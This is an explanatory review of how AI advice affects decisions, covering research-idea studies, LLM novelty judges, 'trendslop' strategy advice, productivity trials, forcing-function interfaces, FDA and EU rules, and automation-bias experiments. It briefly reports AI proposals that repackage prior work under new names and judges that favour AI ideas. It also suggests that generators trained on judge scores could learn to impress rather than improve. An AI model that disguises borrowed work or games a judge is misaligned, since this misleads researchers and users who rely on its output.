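The human proposals may have been fairly easy to beat. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also found novelty and quality hard to judge. When Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether the proposal was among the best or the worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

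Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas were any good by recruiting 43 researchers to carry them out. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea; 19 got a human's idea and 24 got one of the AI's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

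| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas after testing | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored about a point lower for novelty after people carried them out, although those people had changed only details of the experiments. Some of the original score therefore seems to have come from the impression the proposals made. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. Once reviewers could see results, they noticed small gains, missing comparisons and high costs.

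One AI proposal planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The person who carried out the project replaced the raters with an AI judge, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Six of the AI ideas had a human study replaced like this, but none of the human ideas did. An idea generator faces no penalty for proposing an expensive study, because it doesn't have to run it. These replacements explain only a small part of the drop, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when the researchers left those six out.

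Other differences between the groups may have contributed. People spent fewer hours on the AI ideas than on the human ones (94 against 113), although reviewers rated the code about equally good. The 24 AI ideas also started with higher scores for expected effectiveness than AI ideas generally received in the first study, so part of that fall may be chance. After testing, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure in the table, but none of these gaps was statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether they were worse than the human ones.

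Neither set of reviewers was told to look for copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had borrowed from existing work and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the same AI system, and the rest were examples that other researchers had published. The experts found 12 (24%) that copied a method outright or took a large part of it from a few papers without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Including cases in which those authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36%.

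Two of the confirmed cases were among the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had chosen to publish. One described a "resonance graph" for measuring a model's uncertainty, a method that an earlier paper had used under the plainer name "weighted adjacency matrix". The new name made a known technique look original, and the reviewers in the first study hadn't recognised it. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but their evidence is also consistent with ordinary rewording.

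People who expect to find copying may see too much of it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's similarity score by at least two points out of five. The study also can't show whether human proposals borrow less, because all 50 documents were AI-written. In the first study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal wasn't new, and those reviews covered both human and AI ideas.

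These experiments mostly used a model from 2024, but more recent work suggests that the weakness in execution has lasted. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) found that AI proposals trailed human papers by 11 points in overall rating. The comparison is demanding, because researchers can drop what didn't work before they finish a paper. The gap in execution was larger for proposals with no human counterpart (15 points) than for those that resembled a human paper (8 points).

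AI ideas also tend to resemble one another. In the first study, the AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that newer models' ideas tend to connect existing lines of work or combine methods, while human papers vary more. If hundreds of researchers ask the same model for a project, it could give many of them the same idea, which would soon stop being new to the field even if none of them had seen it before.

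### Asking an AI whether an idea is new

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge novelty instead. Sternlicht and colleagues tested six such judges on pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated 2026 conference submission that reviewers had praised as original. An older Claude model generated the other from only the name of the research area.

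One version of the prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, and asked which one. When the researchers removed the mention of reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The accuracy figures assume that the human idea was always the more novel one. An expert who checked 30 of the pairs agreed in every case. The changes in verdict don't depend on that assumption.

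Letting the judges read related papers helped only some of them. One judge correctly called an idea novel but, after receiving a paper on each half of the idea, dismissed the combination as nothing new. Giving judges more time to reason made little difference. Two specialised novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

In a comparison of two idea generators, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. It moved the stronger system's share of wins by as much as 29 percentage points. A developer could try several reasonable prompts and publish the result that favoured its own product.

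AI judges may also be too generous to AI ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The study's 25,139 expert ratings did not support that preference.

A sensible explanation from the judge is little assurance that its score is right. Schopf and Färber found that, on 1,381 research ideas, models gave reasons much like those of human reviewers but often reached different scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a small test in which a judge compared the version of an idea that its authors had carried out with a rewrite that nobody had tested. Reading only the text, the judge preferred the untested rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs.

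Training an idea generator on such scores would probably teach it to impress the judge, much as biased reward models can teach assistants to overstate their confidence. This is also an inference, because these studies tested the judges but didn't train any models on their scores.

### Fashionable strategy advice

Managers who ask for a business strategy can mistake a fashionable answer for a new one. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, March 2026) uses "trendslop" for language models' tendency to choose buzzwords over reasoned solutions. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Each time, the model had to choose between two strategies, such as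 automating jobs and using technology to help the people who do them.

The researchers varied the wording of the question and the kind of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, but the models kept recommending the same side on most of the seven choices. They recommended standing out over competing on price, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and focusing on the long term over the short term. The models largely agreed with one another except on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Romasanta and colleagues attribute these leanings to the training text, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commodification" has unpleasant ones.

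AI advice can look original without containing any new ideas. A model can mention a company's products, staff and rivals in every paragraph and still recommend what it would recommend to anyone else. A manager learns nothing about her own company from a recommendation that doesn't depend on the facts about it, and her competitors can get the same advice from the same chatbot.

The forced choices make the results harder to interpret, because giving everyone the same answer can be reasonable. Suppose standing out is the right strategy for 70% of companies, and a short description doesn't show which ones. A consultant who recommends it to every client will be right 70% of the time. One who recommends it to a random 70% of clients, to make her advice look more varied, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Uniform advice is a fault only if the descriptions contain facts that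 should have changed it.

*AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, reports that models favoured long-term strategies even where short-term measures could be critical to a company's survival, and that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the biases only modestly.

A good consultant might also refuse to choose between some of these options, since a company can automate its invoicing and also give its designers better tools. When the researchers didn't force a choice, models often recommended both options, and ChatGPT sometimes did so even when asked to pick one. The university's summary calls this a "hybrid trap", because mixed strategies can leave a company without clear priorities. That warning is fair for a company trying to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive seller, but much less so for one combining automation with better tools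 for its staff. Treating mixed answers as a fault also means that a model can be marked down both for picking the popular option and for declining to pick.

A fairer test would use pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as how many months of cash the company has left, and check whether the recommendation changes. Human consultants should face the same cases, since they follow fashions too.

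The training text alone could produce trendslop, so it isn't evidence that anyone rewards AI advisers for sounding modern. Romasanta and colleagues still think models are useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, found that AI help increased the number of alternatives the students produced, though its title suggests they also had less strategic focus.

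### When a proof can settle the question

AI can still produce ideas that are new to the field. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The result contradicts *Mean Articulation Machines*, an earlier paper on AI and business strategy, which claims that language models can't make novel scientific breakthroughs because of their architecture.

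By July 2026, a counterexample found with an AI model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In these cases, a model can't succeed just by sounding original. Mathematicians had been looking for answers to these problems for decades, so a correct one is almost certainly new to the field. They can check whether it is correct without relying on the model's tone or wording. Checking also limits the harm from failed attempts. In Khaitan and colleagues' test of open conjectures, ChatGPT settled only nine of 87, but a mathematician could keep those nine and discard the rest.

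A valid proof doesn't show that a result is important, or how much the argument draws on earlier work. With research proposals and business strategies, people usually can't even tell whether an idea works until somebody tries it. In the execution study, researchers spent about 94 hours trying each AI idea, and a company may need years.

Checking whether someone has already published an idea is quicker, but finding the right paper is hard. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 88.8% of the time when it saw a proposal beside its source, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to search for the source. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of a smaller sample of 36. An adviser could help by naming the closest earlier work alongside each idea, but when Gupta and Pruthi asked models to do something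 similar, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers.

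## Speed, single answers and the time left to check

Many people use an AI adviser to save time, but checking its advice takes time. A company can make its product look efficient by having it give quick, short, decisive answers. Whether those answers save time depends on how long people spend checking them and fixing the mistakes.

### Apparent and real efficiency

An adviser appears efficient when its output is fast, short and decisive, but its real efficiency is the number of good decisions people make per hour, counting the time they spend checking its advice and fixing mistakes.

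Suppose an insurance clerk needs 20 minutes to settle a claim and always gets it right. A tool cuts this to 15 minutes, but two of every 100 recommendations it makes contain an error that later takes five hours to fix. Over 100 claims, the tool saves 500 minutes but adds 600 minutes of corrections.

| | Time on 100 claims | Time on repairs | Good decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 33 h 20 min | none | 3.00 |
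| Tool, no checking | 25 h | 10 h | 2.86 |
| Tool, two-minute check | 28 h 20 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.24 |

In the last row, the clerk checks every recommendation for two minutes and catches three-quarters of the errors before they do any damage. The checks make the tool look slower, but it now saves time overall, unlike in the earlier rows.

The clerk could easily miss the loss in the middle row. The chance of no errors in ten claims is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so most clerks would then honestly report that the tool had saved them 50 minutes. If another department fixes the errors, they might never learn of the loss.

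### What people report and what the clock shows

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the developers could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

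*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. Even at the time, the result didn't hold for all programmers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, and those with AI were about 21% faster, though the estimate was imprecise.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both probably understate the speedup, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do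 without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

METR's latest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so this pilot shows only that the newer model helped more than the older one. Participants could also time the program to measure their progress, which makes bad advice much easier to spot than it would be in a business plan.

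People's own estimates of AI's benefits have stayed high. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers can be sincere, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needed one.

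Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were far from a random sample. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

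### Counting output and acceptance

Firms that count what people produce instead of relying on opinion can still be misled. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

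Much of the missing gain seems to have been lost in review. Colleagues took longer to check code, commented more and sent a larger share back for revision. Engineers saw the time they saved writing code, but some of the work had shifted to reviewers. The study assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, and its measures of finished work could miss improvements in quality. Still, a firm that counted only lines of code would have greatly overestimated its gain.

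Acceptance rates have a different flaw, because they count following a wrong recommendation as a success. Suppose 90 of a tool's 100 recommendations are right. A user who accepts them all gives it an acceptance rate of 100%, while a user who accepts all the right ones and catches eight of the ten errors gives it 92%. A vendor trying to maximise acceptance would therefore have a reason to remove whatever helped the second user find the errors.

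### Interfaces that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these features on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its advice immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to either decide before seeing the advice, click to see it or wait 30 seconds for it.

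| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who followed it fell from 64% with immediate advice to 48% with the forcing designs. But accuracy across all meals barely changed. The middle row, which can be worked out from the other two, suggests this may be because people also rejected some good advice.

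The designs took extra time and produced almost no extra right answers, so they may well have reduced the number of good decisions per hour. They would still be worthwhile if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice. A doctor might be willing to reject three harmless prescriptions to avoid one dangerous one, but someone choosing lunch probably wouldn't make a similar trade.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but they trusted and liked them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The correlations support the claim more clearly, because the more people trusted or liked the interface they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose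 between designs by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that left its users more exposed to the AI's errors.

A later experiment found a similar mismatch. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging the AI's draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding. But they found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a key step changed. Combining the two prompts had no clear benefit and may have made things worse.

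Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people also benefited less in the meal experiment.

Slowing people down only when they are likely to over-rely on AI would waste less time. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Making the AI look thoughtful by showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low did neither. A product using the first method would need a way to measure its user's trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer from behavior.

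### When a short answer is better

Making warnings longer can lead people to ignore them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, ten of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert catches nine of them but also goes off for 10% of the other 990. Staff then get 108 alerts, of which 99 are false. At two minutes each, they spend 3.6 hours reading them. If each alert also included a page of evidence that took five more minutes to read, they would spend 12.6 hours. People who get 11 false alarms for every real one will tend to stop reading the alerts, and may then ignore the nine correct ones.

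Extra options also have a drawback. In an influential experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, doctors offered two alternatives to a patient's existing treatment were more likely to leave it unchanged than doctors offered only one. If options suggested by software have the same effect, adding a second one for balance could delay a change that the patient needs.

Delay can do more harm than a mistake. A 30-second wait matters little when someone is choosing lunch, but a doctor treating a stroke may have no time to read the evidence, so somebody has to check the software before the emergency. US medical regulation makes a similar distinction.

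### One recommendation under the FDA's rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
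3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In January, the FDA (2026) revised its guidance on how it interprets these criteria, then replaced that version on the 29th. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to police. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the first 2026 version with the 2022 guidance.

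| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| A patient's risk score for a disease | Regulated as a device | No enforcement for some scores, such as long-term heart risk |
| Explaining how the software works | Detailed description | A general summary may be enough |
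| Time-critical advice | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |

Software can now recommend a single antibiotic without the vendor having to add others just to make a list. That is sensible when the others would be wrong, but it is hard to decide when only one option is appropriate. The FDA's examples include software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", though National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge this.

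Suppose a vendor's diagnostic software is overconfident. It shows only one diagnosis whenever it gives that diagnosis a probability of 95% or higher, but such diagnoses are right only 75% of the time. In a quarter of these cases, the doctor will see a wrong diagnosis and no alternatives. The vendor can avoid this by checking the software's calibration before setting the threshold.

The fourth criterion is meant to protect doctors from this kind of error. The FDA recommends telling them what the software is for, what information it uses, how its developers built and tested it, and which patient data are missing. In one FDA example, software that ranks treatments for depression remains a device because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant facts first, with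 more detail for those who want it.

These recommendations don't specifically call for the software's confidence in each case. A doctor who has the chance to review the software's recommendation may still not do so, since people often accept a plausible explanation without checking the evidence.

The FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions won't have time to check the software's advice. It defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no alert told them to. It argues that this bias grows under time pressure, so time-critical software can't meet the fourth criterion. The FDA may not enforce its device requirements for a tool that estimates someone's future heart risk from routine information, but it does for one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Sepsis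 and stroke alarms also remain devices. Hospitals can still use them, but vendors must meet the FDA's requirements.

The evidence for this argument is thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute. Cooley is a law firm that advises software developers, but the criticism is fair. More recent experiments show that people follow wrong AI advice, though the ones described here don't establish how much urgency increases this tendency.

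### Looser rules, or much the same

According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the FDA is taking a more hands-off approach that will let more products reach the market without its review. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has become more permissive, but ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can do harm if nobody has validated them properly.

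Covington, another law firm, sees no fundamental shift in the FDA's approach to urgent software, although the agency moved much of its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Automation bias also now comes under the fourth criterion, and software has to meet all four. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* overlooks this when it treats the removal of urgency and automation bias from the third criterion as a loosening of the rules.

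Both sides are right, but about different products. The rules are looser for a tool that recommends one treatment at a routine appointment, but little has changed for one that tells an emergency doctor what to do immediately. The boundary is unclear because the FDA doesn't define "time-critical". The FDA could also easily reverse this loosening, since it has only promised not to enforce rules that it says still apply. As Covington notes, the guidance offers no new policy on health chatbots for patients, so it settles little about the advice that most people get from AI.

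### What the EU requires

In the United States, letting a doctor review software's reasoning can help it avoid regulation as a medical device, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients, as well as AI in some medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because somebody asks it for advice.

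Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limits and the circumstances that could create risks. They must also be concise and clear, so a provider can't comply by burying a warning in hundreds of pages.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it while it runs can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions to people. A provider might respond by publishing an error rate under Article 13 and adding a button for rejecting the advice under Article 14.

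Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. So a hospital or bank can't assume from the original timetable that its supplier already has to comply.

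Neither article sets a minimum time for checking. A bank could give a loan officer clear instructions, training on automation bias and a button to reject the software's advice, then expect a decision every 30 seconds. The Act requires oversight to be effective, but it leaves regulators and courts to decide whether 30 seconds is enough.

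## How far human decisions are distorted

Many experiments confirm that people often follow AI advice they should reject, a tendency called automation bias that worries regulators. But very few show whether the same people would have decided better if the advice had looked less certain.

### What a study would have to do

To measure distortion, researchers have to give two randomly assigned groups the same advice, presented honestly to one and with inflated confidence to the other, and compare their decisions. They also need a group without advice to determine how much of the damage comes from the presentation.

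Suppose software recommends the wrong drug. Without advice, 70 of 100 doctors choose the right one. When the software presents its recommendation as certain, only 40 do. When it shows its actual estimate, a 55% chance that the recommendation is right, 55 do. The wrong advice presented as certain therefore reduces the number of right decisions by 30, and the certain tone accounts for 15 of them. A study that left out the version with the actual estimate would find the drop of 30 but couldn't determine how much of it was due to the tone.

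Trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording whether people follow the advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), clinicians, most of them nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The share of wrong advice matters too, because anything that makes people more suspicious will look like an improvement if every recommendation is wrong.

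Most of the evidence falls well short of this test. Many studies compare people with and without AI advice, or people given correct advice with people given wrong advice. These comparisons can show how much harm bad advice does, but not why people believed it. Studies that keep the advice the same and change how it is displayed come closer, but the new display usually adds information as well as changing how confident the advice looks.

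### When an answer is always on offer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

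In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used its saved answers instead, and in the last one the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table gives each result as a share of the six questions.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
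|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

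With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they would have answered correctly on their own. Across the groups without payment, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among people paid for accuracy, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Rating their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which could explain why fewer said "I don't know" in that experiment. The researchers dropped the confidence question afterwards.

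Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When they had the choice, they consulted the AI a little less often than unpaid participants did, for example 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3 in experiment 3. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points. In experiments 3 and 4, it also raised these groups' share of "I don't know" answers by about six points, but that share remained far below that of the groups without AI. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline.

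In experiment 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents each over six questions under the payment rule. Those without AI lost about 3 cents each, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these experiments don't measure AI's net effect on decisions. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. People who relied just as heavily on one of those models might have answered more questions correctly than people working alone.

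Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to decline can't be sensible delegation, since the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and someone used to better chatbots could reasonably have expected this one to be right that often. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. They also didn't vary how confident the AI's answers sounded, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a confident tone from the effect of having an answer to copy.

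### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads doctors even in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

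Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six invented cases after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given recommendations without the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points.

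The planted errors probably did more damage than this average suggests. If they affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed set of recommendations was worse than no recommendations.

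People can agree with a wrong AI recommendation without having been influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors handled 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was displayed and 38.8% if it was hidden. More than two-thirds of the agreement that looked like over-reliance would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The 17-point difference between the two conditions could be due to chance.

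Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. Across all consultations, the assistant raised the share with at least one correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The comparison favors the assistant because the doctors had no other reference tools, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that looked at right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often made diagnoses less accurate. But in some of these studies it also lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow it.

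### The same advice with a different display

A 2026 trial comes closer to testing distortion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI could consult the same ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

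The trial kept the advice fixed and assessed the doctors' work rather than their trust. But the traffic light averaged the assessments of three models from different families, so doctors who saw it got a second opinion as well as a sign of ChatGPT's own doubts. That second opinion could have helped them however ChatGPT had expressed itself. The benefit would also probably be smaller if fewer than half of the recommendations were wrong.

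Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several ways of displaying AI advice while keeping the AI's accuracy at 60%. On visual puzzles, people got 24.6% right working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI. It made no significant difference whether they saw only the AI's answer or also an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or probabilities for all the options. Different groups saw answers from different models, so the advice wasn't strictly the same.

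The display mattered much more on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. People who saw only ChatGPT-5's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. Adding an explanation from the model raised the score to 72.5%. People became more likely to accept right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5% for the answer alone) and to replace wrong ones with the right answer (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). An explanation gives people an argument to check, so this improvement is weak evidence about the effect of tone. The figures are imprecise because each group had only 20 people.

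In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from AI models that were all 70% accurate. Making the models seem more human made them look more useful on some tasks but didn't change performance on average. Agreement between the models had more influence. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to go along. A product could therefore make its advice more persuasive by showing several assistants that agree, even if the confidence shown for each one is honest.

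### When going against a recommendation feels costly

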